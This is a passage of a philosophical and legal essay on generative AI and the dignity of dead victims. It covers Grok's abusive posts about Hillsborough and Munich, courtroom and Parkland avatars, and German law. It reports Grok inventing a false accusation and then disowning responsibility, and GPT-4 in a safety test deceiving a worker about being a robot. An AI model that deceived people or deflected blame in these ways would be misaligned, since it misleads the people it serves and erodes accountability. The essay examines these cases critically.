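Merely crude material is harder to classify. English football treats it as serious whether or not it contains a lie. Since the 2023/24 season, supporters who sing or post abuse about the other side's dead have faced stadium bans and possible prosecution, according to the Premier League's *Liverpool and Man Utd unite to educate about tragedy chanting*. Liverpool's and Manchester United's charitable foundations also teach schoolchildren about Hillsborough and Munich together. People who sing about a disaster at its survivors are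 using the deaths to taunt them, which goes beyond the kind of offence that Waldron sets aside. A crude joke shared among strangers may still wrong the dead, but the wider community has a weaker complaint.

### What the European Court decided

The European Court of Human Rights weighed a community's dignity against free speech in *Perinçek v. Switzerland*. Swiss courts had convicted and fined Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, for telling audiences in Switzerland that the Armenian genocide was an "international lie". On 15 October 2015 the Court's Grand Chamber held by ten votes to seven that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression (Voorhoof 2016, *European Court of Human Rights*).

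Armenians nevertheless won an important point. In the judgment, which the site Consulta Online reproduces, the judges treated the dignity of the dead and that of their living descendants as separate interests. They accepted that the right to private life covers respect for Armenians' own dignity and that of their ancestors, including respect for an identity built around the memory of genocide. They relied partly on an earlier case about a newspaper article that could be read as suggesting a dead Ukrainian footballer had collaborated with the Gestapo. The Court had found that the article affected his son's rights, though only indirectly and marginally.

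Perinçek won because he disputed the legal label of genocide without denying the massacres, spoke on a subject of public debate, and directed his anger mainly at "imperialist" powers. The majority found no contempt for the victims and no abusive terms. He had also spoken at only three events, about ninety years after the killings. But the judges accepted that statements about a traumatic history might seriously damage a group's dignity if they were particularly virulent and spread in a form that was "impossible to ignore". They compared such statements to homophobic leaflets that campaigners had left in school pupils' lockers.

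The seven dissenters thought that a state may punish someone for insulting the memory of a people that has suffered genocide, and that Perinçek had done so. They also objected to the weight the majority gave to the passage of time, and asked whether Holocaust denial would become acceptable in twenty or thirty years.

The Court has not decided a case about mocking videos, but its reasoning suggests that much of what protected Perinçek would not protect someone who makes them. A clip that ridicules murdered people contributes little to any debate and shows the contempt that the majority did not find in his speeches. When a platform keeps showing the clip to mourners, that is more like the leaflets in the lockers than a speech at a rally. However, the judges stressed that a criminal conviction is a severe response when civil remedies exist. The Armenians' claim also depended on ethnic identity,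 which football supporters could not rely on, although bereaved families might be able to use the footballer's case.

The same reasoning is less useful against a calmly worded repetition of the Hillsborough lie. The majority said that bans on Holocaust denial are justified less by the certainty of the facts than by the antisemitism that denial carries in countries that lived through Nazism, so proving that a statement about the past is false is not enough to justify a ban. The Court has also held that some forty years after a traumatic event, states should not treat controversial remarks about it as severely as they might have after ten or twenty. Forty years will have passed since Hillsborough in 2029, when many of the supporters whom the police blamed will be in their fifties and sixties.

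## Who does the wrong: the user, the company or the system?

In early March 2026, Grok generated a defence in its replies to users as football clubs complained about its posts on Hillsborough and Munich. The defence attributed the posts to users who had "prompted me explicitly for vulgar roasts" and ended with "No initiation of harm on my end", Inside World Football reports. On 9 March, Wifredo Fernández, who works on government affairs at X, told British MPs that there had been "some unacceptable generated responses" and that engineers were investigating, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

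Those answers conflict. If Grok merely did what users told it to do, the engineers had nothing to fix. Grok's reply also can't be taken as the company's position, because it is generated text like the posts it defends. In January, after Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children, a "heartfelt apology note" from it circulated. A user had asked it to write the note, according to Futurism's *Buck Stopper*. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots lack the agency that an apology requires. User Mag's *is anyone going to take accountability* objects that quoting such text makes it look as if someone has taken responsibility when nobody has.

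Still, Elon Musk has made much the same argument that his chatbot generated. He wrote in January that Grok generates images only when users request them, according to Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* (2026). Around the same time, an X user compared Grok to a pen, which doesn't decide what gets written. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reports that Musk and X responded by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

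### The person who asks

Musk is right that users can be to blame. One user asked Grok to "really try to offend" a rival club's fans, according to Sports Illustrated's *‘Sickening, Irresponsible’—Man Utd, Liverpool Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle*. *Insults, Free Speech and Offensiveness* argues that an insult is wrong because it aims to denigrate someone, and that hurt feelings are only evidence that the insult got through. A person who asks for jokes about a fatal crash has that aim, even if an AI writes the jokes.

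But users don't choose everything they get. The reported requests were for vulgarity and offence, and Grok added the false accusation against Liverpool's supporters. Sky Sports reports that when an account with Celtic branding asked for vulgar comments about Rangers and told Grok not to hold back, Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox disaster. People who order abuse and accept whatever arrives are reckless about what it contains, so they share the blame for the falsehood, just as a man who pays a writer to slander his neighbour shares the blame with the writer.

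### Printers, caricaturists and gun sellers

A pen is a poor comparison for a system that composes sentences, because a pen contributes nothing to them. A printer is a little closer. If a customer brought in a finished leaflet mocking the Munich dead, we would mostly blame the customer, who wrote every word, though a printer who read the leaflet and still printed it would deserve some blame. But Grok's users supplied only a subject and a tone, and the system wrote the text.

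Prompting a generative system to depict a dead person resembles hiring a caricaturist. The client names the victim and perhaps supplies a photograph, but the artist chooses the pose, the expression and the joke. An artist who draws a murdered woman laughing about her own shooting can't excuse himself by saying he followed instructions, because he contributed much of the cruelty and could have turned the job down.

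However, a caricaturist sees each commission, whereas presumably nobody at xAI read the requests about Hillsborough before Grok answered them. The company makes its decisions earlier, when it trains the model and writes its standing instructions. It is like a studio owner who employs thousands of caricaturists and tells them to turn almost nobody away. The owner may never see a particular drawing, but has decided that such drawings will be made.

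There is evidence that xAI made such decisions. In July 2025, after Grok had produced hate speech, a statement on its account, quoted by Willison (2025), said the problem came partly from an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, which had led Grok to match unsavoury posts when it should have refused. Musk said in January that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, so the company thought it could make Grok refuse. In March, Sky Sports saw some requests for vulgar comments go unanswered, which may mean that xAI had already blocked certain terms. *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026) reports that Sky News also found profane posts about Islam and Hinduism, so the problem wasn't limited to football.

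A gun seller has a better excuse than the caricaturist, because the buyer decides later and elsewhere what to do with the gun. The seller loses that excuse if the customer says whom he means to shoot, and someone who asks a model for abuse about a disaster has made the purpose just as clear. Unlike the gun seller, the company also keeps control of its product, since the model runs on computers it controls and composes each reply after the request arrives. A developer that lets anyone download a model is more like an ordinary gun seller. It can't refuse a request it never receives, so its responsibility depends mainly on how it trained the model and whether it should have released it.

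People at xAI could have predicted a post like the Hillsborough one, though not its exact words, from what Grok had produced the previous July and in January. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an analysis that put Grok's output of undressed images in January at about 6,700 an hour. English clubs had also been warning supporters for years about chants mocking the other side's dead. Because this kind of post was foreseeable, it would be hard for the company to argue that it falls into a "responsibility gap". The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave such a gap, where people look for someone to blame but nobody had enough control or foresight to deserve it. His example was a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour.

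Profit makes it harder to excuse the company, because a business that gains from a risky activity has less justification for leaving other people to bear the harm. One MP asked the platforms how much of their revenue came from engagement with false information. Fernández had no figure, but said that posts carrying a community note, a correction written by X users, could not earn money.

### Can a language model insult anyone?

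The company would have a stronger defence if Grok were a wrongdoer in its own right. That depends partly on whether Grok's words mean anything. On an influential view associated with the philosopher Paul Grice, words have meaning in use because a speaker intends to communicate something. If Grok intends nothing, then on this view its apparent accusation against Liverpool's supporters has no meaning.

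In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that this view is wrong even about people. Their examples include the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Listeners hear the speaker mistakenly calling Reagan "her", although Thatcher is the obvious woman to mean, and they still hear it that way if the speaker explains that he meant Thatcher. So the rules of English seem to fix what "her" refers to, whatever the speaker intends. Stone and Stojnić conclude that when a chatbot arranges English words into a coherent conversation, its sentences have their ordinary meanings and can be true or false, even if the chatbot has no mind. On their account, the Hillsborough accusation is as false coming from Grok as it was coming from the police.

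A system can produce a false sentence without insulting anyone. Meibauer (2026), in *Hate speech and speech-act theory*, treats insulting as an act that aims to trigger a feeling in the person addressed, so a system with no aims could not perform it. An essay from Belgrade's law faculty, *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, calls the machine's version "an insult by statistical association".

Daly (2018), in *On Insults*, seems to leave more room for Grok itself to have insulted the dead, because she defines an insult as an expression of a lack of due regard and allows that some are unintended. A speaker at a funeral who gets the dead man's name wrong may insult him without meaning to, but that speaker could have taken more care. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that current chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that respect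 between persons requires. If so, Grok had no regard to withhold, and the disregard in its posts came from the people who asked for them and the people who built a product that would write them. Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, similarly argue that although an artificial girlfriend's output may not generally count as speech, the way companies set up the product communicates an unjust view of women. By the same reasoning, a product that will joke about any death on request conveys its company's attitude to the dead.

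Philosophers also disagree about whether AI systems could be moral agents, meaning agents that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what they do. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes one camp that thinks a sufficiently complex system could qualify through rationality, interaction and judgement about norms. Another camp denies this, arguing that the systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Keshet (2026) takes the sceptical side in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that the randomness in how a model generates its next word is not choice, and that the model does not commit itself to what it says.

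There is some evidence on the other side. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model planned in its written reasoning to hide that it was, and then did so. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that this might amount to a communicative intention in a limited sense, although people had set the goal. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find weighty arguments for and against the idea that chatbots make assertions.

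Holding a chatbot accountable is harder than attributing intentions to it. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn point out that nothing is good or bad for such systems, so losing credibility does not harm them. Philip Nickel calls it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for an assertion. Several philosophers therefore treat the chatbot as a proxy through which a company or its engineers speak.

Löhr rejects that solution in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. He imagines an assistant, Alexa 2.0, that agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't. In his view, Amazon isn't answerable to the customer for the cold dinner, because it sold a device that learns by making mistakes. Löhr thinks we must either extend our notion of responsibility to the chatbot or accept that we have no language for what it does. But the gap he describes is between a speaker and a listener, and the Hillsborough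 families were not talking to Grok. He also accepts that a company is responsible when its chatbot produces racist remarks, because it can fix the problem. Abuse of the dead seems more like racist remarks than a failure to turn on an oven.

If some future system is a moral agent, as some argue is possible, both it and its developer would deserve blame for insulting the bereaved. Staff who insult mourners on request deserve blame, and so does an employer who trained them to do it.

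### Three harder cases

The user, the company and the public all played a part in the football posts. Responsibility is less obvious when one of them is not involved.

A man asks an image generator for a degrading picture of a murdered woman, laughs at it and deletes it. Her family never finds out and the public record does not change. On Meibauer's account this is not an insult, because the man addressed nobody. One stranger's private amusement also barely affects a wish like Marian's to be remembered with respect. But secrecy did not excuse the man who abused a comatose patient, and if pictures can degrade people as well, secrecy does not excuse this man completely. Most people would say that imagining the scene wrongs nobody, and a pencil sketch burned immediately is not much worse. A realistic picture is further from a thought, because it is made with someone else's product and looks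 like a record of a real event. The woman probably has a complaint, though a slight one unless the picture is sexual.

The company doesn't need to settle that before refusing, because when the request arrives it can't know whether the user will delete the picture or send it to her mother. That uncertainty hardly arises with Grok's public replies. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* points out that Grok posts its output directly to X, while other image generators work in closed environments.

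The false portraits of the police officers Tom Clough and Matthew Blades were apparently made without malice. Cleveland Police released real photographs of both men, according to Full Fact, so the error was avoidable. A newspaper that prints the wrong face beside an obituary owes the family a correction and an apology, even if it meant well. People who post a false portrait as a tribute owe something similar, and so does the company whose system invents a face for a named man without making that clear. The invisible watermark helped fact-checkers trace the picture, but mourners couldn't see it.

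Companies have tried to avoid responsibility for such mistakes. In LG München I (2026), a Munich court considered AI summaries in Google's search results that wrongly linked two publishing businesses to scams. The publishers said the system had mixed in information about unrelated companies. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and so was liable only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. The court attributed the generated answers to Google and prohibited most of the statements. The ruling shows that a company can be held responsible for a generated mistake, but because the case concerned existing businesses, it doesn't show that such a mistake can wrong the dead.

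When a system publishes its own reply, the user isn't the publisher. In August 2025 Grok answered a German user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, which denied receiving any. In LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court granted a temporary injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that the operator, which heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies as xAI, must answer for the AI-written statements on Grok's account and had made them its own by presenting them there. The judges also doubted that readers discount what a chatbot tells them, since Grok describes its answers as based on facts.

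The injunction was provisional and concerned a false statement about a living organisation. A crude joke about Munich makes no claim that a court could find false. But the reasoning about whose statement it is applies equally to jokes, because Grok's posts about the dead appeared on the same account and xAI had as much control over them.

### What the company owes

Because xAI cannot shift responsibility for these posts to its users, what it should do depends on which view of the wrong is correct. If only the bereaved can be wronged, the company should concentrate on what is likely to reach them, by keeping its system from publishing abuse and acting quickly when a family complains. On this view, a picture that a user makes and then deletes matters only because it might have reached them.

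If the wrong lies partly in damage to a shared record, the company would have to change what the model produces, not just remove posts. Ian Byrne, an MP who was at Hillsborough, said that Grok let the old lies "carry on in an industrial form", according to Goal's *'Sickening'*. Kant's right against lies leads to a similar duty, which covers invented accusations against any dead person, even one no community remembers.

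Theories that count the dead person as a victim imply stricter duties for the company. On the desire-frustration account, it should by default refuse requests to mock the deaths of adults, with exceptions for people who agreed to a use of their likeness, as Val Kilmer did. If degradation is wrong in itself, the company should refuse to make a degrading picture even if the user promises to label it or keep it private, and even if it shows a dead two-year-old who never formed a wish about it.

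## When is it acceptable to recreate a dead victim?

A company that refused every request to depict the dead would avoid these wrongs but also turn away people with good reasons to ask. Journalists and historians do not need a family's permission to describe someone who has died. If they did, a dead torturer's children could block accounts of what he did.

Novelists invent what the dead thought and said. In *Lincoln in the Bardo* (2017), George Saunders has Abraham Lincoln's son Willie, who died in 1862 aged 11, talk among the ghosts in the cemetery on the night after his funeral. Like the TikTok accounts that recreate James Bulger, the novel makes a dead child speak and earns its maker money. But nobody who knew Willie is alive, the novel is a serious attempt to imagine his father's grief, and no reader could mistake a page of prose for a recording. These differences make the novel acceptable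 even though Saunders had no permission.

Satirists need even more freedom. Armando Iannucci's film *The Death of Stalin* (2017) mocks Stalin's death and shows him lying helpless in his own urine. Taken literally, the film is a degrading fabrication. It is also a good joke about a tyranny whose officials were too frightened to call a doctor, and Stalin was responsible for that fear. The Russian culture ministry withdrew the film's licence days before its release there in January 2018, an example of how state-enforced respect for the dead tends to protect the powerful.

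Protesters also use images of the dead. After George Floyd's killing, painters in many countries put his face on walls, mostly without asking his family. Mourners privately recreate people they loved. A widow who uses software at home to read to her in her husband's voice deceives nobody, though he might have disliked the idea.

Estates, the people or companies that inherit a dead person's property and copyrights, can obstruct work about that person. James Joyce's grandson Stephen, who controlled the Joyce estate, said he had destroyed letters from the novelist's daughter Lucia. The scholar Carol Shloss cut material from her 2003 biography of Lucia because of the estate's objections, and had to sue before she could publish it. Ava DuVernay could not use Martin Luther King's speeches in *Selma* (2014) because his estate had already licensed the film rights elsewhere. She wrote new speeches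 that sounded like his instead.

Permission therefore can't be a general condition for depicting the dead. The argument for requiring it is much stronger for a digital replica, a realistic computer-made likeness of someone's face, body or voice, especially one that speaks as "I". This is because a replica involves the ventriloquism that Julie Carpenter described, and a biography or a mural doesn't.

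### What Mamie Till chose to show

When Mamie Till Mobley showed her son Emmett's body to the public, nobody could have known what he would have wanted. She had insisted on opening the box that brought it from Mississippi to Chicago. The undertaker offered to repair the face, and she refused. Tens of thousands of people filed past the coffin, where she had placed photographs of him alive, and *Jet* magazine printed pictures of what his killers had done.

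Her authority came partly from being his mother, but also from telling the truth when others had reason to hide it. At the trial, the defence suggested that the body wasn't Emmett's. The jury acquitted two men, who admitted the killing to a magazine a few months later. Repairing his face would have been kind, but it would have hidden the truth and helped the killers.

Her decision did not give everyone else the same freedom. In 2017 the Whitney Museum in New York exhibited *Open Casket*, a painting by the white artist Dana Schutz based on the photographs. The artist Hannah Black wrote an open letter urging the museum to remove and destroy it, arguing that Schutz was turning Black suffering into material for profit. The museum kept it on show. Black's call to destroy the painting went too far, since artists have to be able to respond to public events. But she was right that Till Mobley, in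 letting people look at her son, had not agreed to every use of him.

### The avatar at the sentencing

Seventy years after Till Mobley showed her son as he was, the family of Christopher Pelkey in Arizona showed him doing something he had never done. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Pelkey, a 37-year-old US Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. The guilty verdicts from Horcasitas's first trial did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

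American courts let victims' families describe their loss before a judge passes sentence. The Washington Post's *Sister creates AI video of slain brother to address his killer* (2025) reports that Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write her statement, and that the family's lawyer advised them to "try to bring him to life". Wales wrote a script in her brother's voice, and her husband made a video of his likeness delivering it. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that the lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, hesitated when she heard about the video the night before the hearing, because she knew of no precedent in Arizona. She changed her mind after watching it.

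The hearing took place in Phoenix on 1 May 2025. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that the judge, Todd Lang, had nearly 50 written statements and that ten people spoke while pictures of Pelkey played. The video came last. The likeness first said it was a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI", and it also called the video "a true representation" of who he was. It told Horcasitas that in another life the two men could have been friends, and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

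"I loved that AI," Lang said. He thought the forgiveness was genuine and matched the character that others had described. He also noticed that the family had let Pelkey speak "from his heart as you saw it", even though they were angry and had asked for the maximum sentence, according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). Lang then imposed ten and a half years, when prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven. This was the standard term for the offence and also the longest available, because the state had not alleged anything that would justify more.

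Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge, and compared the effect to that of a powerful film. She said it is hard to convey a 37-year life in a two-hour hearing. In KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026), she described her goal as "to humanize Chris".

#### What the appeal judges decided

Because Horcasitas's lawyer had not objected at the hearing, the appeal judges could intervene only for "fundamental error", a mistake serious enough to make the proceeding unfair. Horcasitas argued that the video carried "undue emotional weight", a phrase that some headlines later credited to the court, and that a lifelike recreation had an authority that affected the judge. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos that families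 show, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). They also said it was reliable, since Wales had been close to her brother and her script was consistent with a statement he had written, which another brother read out in court.

On 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence and ordered a new hearing. No Arizona court had ruled on such a video before. The judges started from *State v. Rose*, a 2013 decision of the state's supreme court about photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to being too prejudicial, but they recorded a real event. The judges wrote that the Pelkey video instead showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

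The appeal judges' most useful point was that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes the victim would have said and the victim's own voice. A judge who hears a sister say "Chris would have forgiven him" can allow for her love and grief, but when Chris's likeness says it, the judge has to keep remembering that she wrote the line. Lang had heard the explanation at the start of the video, but he still spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". The appeal judges thought that no disclaimer could cure the error, because the likeness went on to claim that it truly represented Pelkey.

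They admitted that the record did not show exactly how the video affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it played a role. They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey that the family had included.

A message of forgiveness could hurt the man it forgave, perhaps because a warm and generous victim makes the killing look worse. Lang imposed the maximum sentence after remarking that he had not heard Pelkey ask for it. The evidence doesn't prove that he would have chosen a shorter term without the video. Simple Justice's *Using AI, Judge Considers Dead Victim Impact (Update)* (2025), a post on a legal blog, condemned the video as a falsehood but doubted that it had influenced him much. Wales says that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though the passage that the appeal judges quoted refers to it several times.

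In *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* (2025), Paul Cassell, who campaigns for victims' rights, called the avatar a useful innovation that courts should generally allow within reasonable limits. One point in its favor is that Horcasitas had every chance to speak while Pelkey had none. But the avatar didn't give Pelkey that chance either, because he had no control over its words. The family already had the statement Pelkey wrote himself.

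Wales has compared the ruling to the early resistance to photographs, which American courts took about 15 years to accept. Courts came to trust photographs because a camera records what is in front of it. Better software will make an avatar more convincing, but the avatar still won't be a record of its subject. Wales says she is prepared to read the script herself at the new hearing, before the same judge. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she told Gault. "The delivery method will." The change matters more than she suggests, because the words will then be evidence of what she believes.

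### Forgiving on someone's behalf

The court had to be fair to Horcasitas, so it did not have to decide whether anyone had wronged Pelkey. Pelkey was a religious man, and his friends recognised him in the video. Nothing in the video demeans him, and if Wales guessed correctly, it thwarted none of his wishes. In that case, the desire-frustration account gives little reason to think the video wronged him.

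But forgiving is an act, and correctly guessing that someone would have forgiven does not mean they did. Simon Wiesenthal, who survived the Nazi camps, described in *The Sunflower* how a dying SS soldier confessed to him that he had helped murder a houseful of Jews and begged for forgiveness. Wiesenthal left without answering, and later asked writers and theologians what he should have done. Several replied that he could not have forgiven the man even if he had wanted to, because only the people in the house could do that.

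By that standard, nobody could forgive Horcasitas for killing Pelkey, though Wales could forgive him for what he did to her. The line in the script is carefully worded, since believing in forgiveness isn't quite the same as saying "I forgive you," but Lang still heard it as Pelkey forgiving his killer. A recreation can mislead in this way even if every word in it is kind and plausible. Viewers are also less likely to question a dead man's generosity, because it doesn't seem to harm anyone.

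The same objection applies to other acts that depend on a person's own decision, such as endorsing a candidate, giving evidence or consenting. Relatives can report what they think the dead person would have decided, but they can't make the decision for that person.

### The Parkland interview

In August 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta, formerly of CNN, published an interview with an AI likeness of Joaquin Oliver, who was 17 when a gunman killed him and 16 others at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents, Manuel and Patricia, had created the avatar and invited Acosta to question it on what would have been their son's 25th birthday. They campaign for gun control and had already used a recreation of him in 2020 to urge people to vote.

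When Acosta asked the avatar how to prevent gun violence, it recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement. Many viewers were appalled, and some pointed out that he could have interviewed survivors of the shooting, who could give their own opinions. Manuel Oliver replied that people troubled by the AI were missing the real problem, which was that someone had shot his son. He knew that the AI could not bring Joaquin back, but he was glad to hear his voice again.

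His parents' agreement makes a large difference. It spares them the injury that Jennifer Crecente's father suffered when he came across her likeness without warning, and they may reasonably think that campaigning against the way their son died honours him. A stranger who made the same avatar would not have the parents' standing.

In one respect, though, Joaquin's avatar is further from him than the Pelkey video was from Pelkey. Wales chose every word of the video and can explain why she believed each was true to her brother. The avatar composed its replies during the conversation, so Joaquin's parents had approved the idea of it but not what it said. Its answer about gun violence was generic enough to have come from almost any campaign leaflet. An interview is also a way of finding out what someone knows or thinks, and Acosta could not learn either about a boy who died seven years earlier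 from a system that predicts plausible words. Most of this difficulty would have gone away if Acosta had introduced the avatar as a memorial that Joaquin's parents had built and interviewed them about it.

### What people think about consent

The objection from ventriloquism is much weaker if the dead person agreed in advance. In *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2023), the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki tested how much this matters to the public. American adults read about a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident, after which a company offers to make a digital version of her. Iwasaki randomly varied only whether she had consented or objected. The recreation was found socially acceptable by 58% of those who read that she had consented and 3% of those who read that she had objected.

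That is a very large effect for one sentence in a story, but around 40% of participants found no digital resurrection acceptable, even with consent, and 59% did not want one for themselves. The experiment concerned an accident and a company's offer to people who knew the woman. It did not cover murder, courtrooms or political campaigns, and American answers may not hold elsewhere.

The figures are most helpful in the common case of a victim who never said whether they would want to be recreated. When most people would refuse to be recreated themselves, treating a victim's silence as consent will usually get their wishes wrong. A bereaved family may know that a particular victim would have agreed, but a stranger has no good reason to assume it.

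### Who may speak for the dead?

Any instructions the dead person left take priority. Robin Williams, for example, restricted the commercial use of his likeness for 25 years after his death, until 2039. Few people leave such instructions.

When a victim left no instructions, close relatives usually know best what the victim would have wanted, and they have to live with the result. But they also have their own aims. Wales wanted to influence a criminal sentence, and the Olivers want new gun laws. Those aims are legitimate, but they mean that a family's permission is more likely to settle the family's complaints than the victim's. Some relatives also forfeit any say. Asiah Kudi's closest relative was the mother who left her alone to die, and in many domestic murders the next of kin is the killer.

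An estate has a weaker claim, because it may exist mainly to manage property. In 2018 King's estate approved a Super Bowl advertisement that played a recording of one of his sermons over pictures of pickup trucks. The recording was genuine, but elsewhere in the same sermon King warned against advertisers who persuade people to buy cars they can't afford. The King Center, which his daughter Bernice runs, said it was not responsible for the decision. The estate, which her brothers controlled, had earlier sued her for his Bible and his Nobel medal. The estate also negotiated with OpenAI over the Sora videos, but its legal power to do so doesn't make it a good guide to what King would have thought.

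If the argument about forgiveness is right, there are some matters on which nobody has the right to speak for the dead. Relatives can still say what they remember and believe, and they can quote what the dead person wrote.

Relatives often disagree, as the friends and family of Eugenia Kuyda's friend Roman did over his chatbot. If they disagree about what the dead person wanted, evidence such as a letter should count for more than the number of relatives on each side. If there is no evidence, a serious objection from one close relative should normally be enough to stop a realistic replica from appearing in public. This favours the objector, but the others lose little because they can still speak about the person in their own names. An objector who has seen a replica of a dead brother speak to an audience can't undo that experience. The objection shouldn't stop an accurate book or news report,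 or a private recreation that the objector need never see.

The documentary *Roadrunner* (2021), about the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, is a mild example. Its director, Morgan Neville, used software to produce Bourdain's voice reading lines that he had written but never recorded, including part of a private email to a friend. The film did not tell viewers that the voice was synthetic. Neville said that he had checked with Bourdain's literary executor and his estranged wife, Ottavia Busia, but she publicly denied having said that Bourdain would have been fine with it. Neville could have avoided this dispute by showing the email on the screen or asking the friend to read it.

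## Which legal systems protect the dignity of the dead?

A widow who objects to an AI-generated version of her husband may have a strong claim, a weak one or none, depending on where she lives. German courts protect the dead person's own interests, which relatives enforce on that person's behalf. In Switzerland and France, a person's rights end at death, and relatives can complain only about how a publication affects them personally. This difference resembles the philosophical dispute over whether the dead person or the bereaved are wronged.

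### How German law protects the dead

A dispute over a novel shaped the German model. Klaus Mann's *Mephisto* (1936) follows an ambitious actor who makes his career by pleasing the Nazis, and many readers recognised him as the actor Gustaf Gründgens. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son sued a publisher that wanted to release the book in West Germany. The courts banned it, and the publisher took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court.

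In 1971 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that only the living have the right to develop their personality, because a person has to exist to exercise it. But Article 1 of the constitution makes human dignity inviolable, and the judges thought that letting anyone degrade people as soon as they died would be inconsistent with it. The state's duty to protect dignity therefore continues after death, though the need for protection shrinks as memory of the dead person fades. The judges split three to three on how to apply this to a work of art, which left the ban on Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* in place. Another publisher issued the novel in 1981, and nobody sued.

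In 2001, in a case about a far-right party's use of a dead mayor's name, the same court held that two things survive death, the respect due to all human beings simply because they are persons and the standing that people earn by what they do with their lives. A murdered toddler has had no time to earn standing, but he is still owed that basic respect, and no judge has to ask what he wanted. German law thus avoids the difficulty that small children pose for the desire-frustration account, but it does so by assuming what the philosophers were trying to prove.

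German law gives the dignity of the dead strong but narrow protection. Because free speech can't outweigh human dignity, judges have to be sparing in finding violations. A publication has to degrade the dead person or grossly distort the life they led, so an unflattering portrait is not enough.

#### Marlene Dietrich and the value of a face

Until 1999, relatives in Germany could stop someone from using a dead person's image but could not claim compensation. Two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, changed this. Both concerned the actress Marlene Dietrich, who had died in 1992. According to *Federal Supreme Court Increases Protection of Posthumous Personality Rights in Advertising* (Griese, 2000), the producer of a musical about Dietrich had let a car maker sell a "Marlene" model and a cosmetics firm advertise a "Marlene look". Another company had advertised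 its environmental record with a reconstructed scene from her film *The Blue Angel*, which shares its name with a German environmental label.

Dietrich's daughter, her only heir, won compensation. The judges reasoned that people who use a face without permission should not be better off than people who ask and pay. They held that the commercial value of a name or image passes to the heirs, who may not be the close relatives. She still had to tolerate the musical itself, because putting a famous person's life on stage is legitimate. In a 2006 case about the actor Klaus Kinski, the court limited the commercial right to ten years after death.

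#### Pictures and insults

Under section 22 of a German law of 1907, anyone who publishes a person's picture needs that person's consent, and for ten years after a death the closest relatives decide instead. Pictures of contemporary history are exempt unless publication harms a legitimate interest of the relatives. *Tod und Recht* (Özgü, 2025), a study of Swiss and German law on the dead, traces the law partly to a scandal in 1898, when two photographers secretly took a picture of Otto von Bismarck on his deathbed, although his family had decided against a public lying-in-state.

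Section 189 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence to defile the memory of a dead person, punishable by a fine or up to two years in prison. The disparagement has to be particularly gross, and prosecutors normally need a complaint from a close relative. After a man shot dead two police officers near Kusel in January 2022, prosecutors used this section, among others, to investigate people who had celebrated the killings online.

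#### Why the family usually gets no money

In December 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to award compensation to the family of a woman who had been killed, over television footage of her body (VI ZR 265/04). Compensation for an injury to someone's dignity is meant mainly to give the victim satisfaction, which a dead person cannot receive. Paying the relatives would compensate them for an injury that was legally hers.

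The court applied similar reasoning to the former chancellor Helmut Kohl. In April 2017 judges in Cologne awarded him €1 million against his former ghostwriter, who had published remarks from their confidential conversations. Kohl died that June, before the award was final, and in 2021 the Federal Court of Justice held that his widow could not inherit it.

These rulings have an odd result. An advertiser who uses a dead film star's face to sell cars owes her heirs a fee, but a broadcaster who shows a murdered woman's body owes her family nothing for the insult to her. The rulings are consistent, since they compensate heirs for the commercial value of a dead person's image but not for harm to the person's dignity. As a result, those who mock dead people who weren't famous risk little money.

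| German protection | Who can use it | What they can get | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity after death | Anyone the dead person appointed, otherwise close relatives | An order to stop, delete or retract | No fixed term; it fades with memory |
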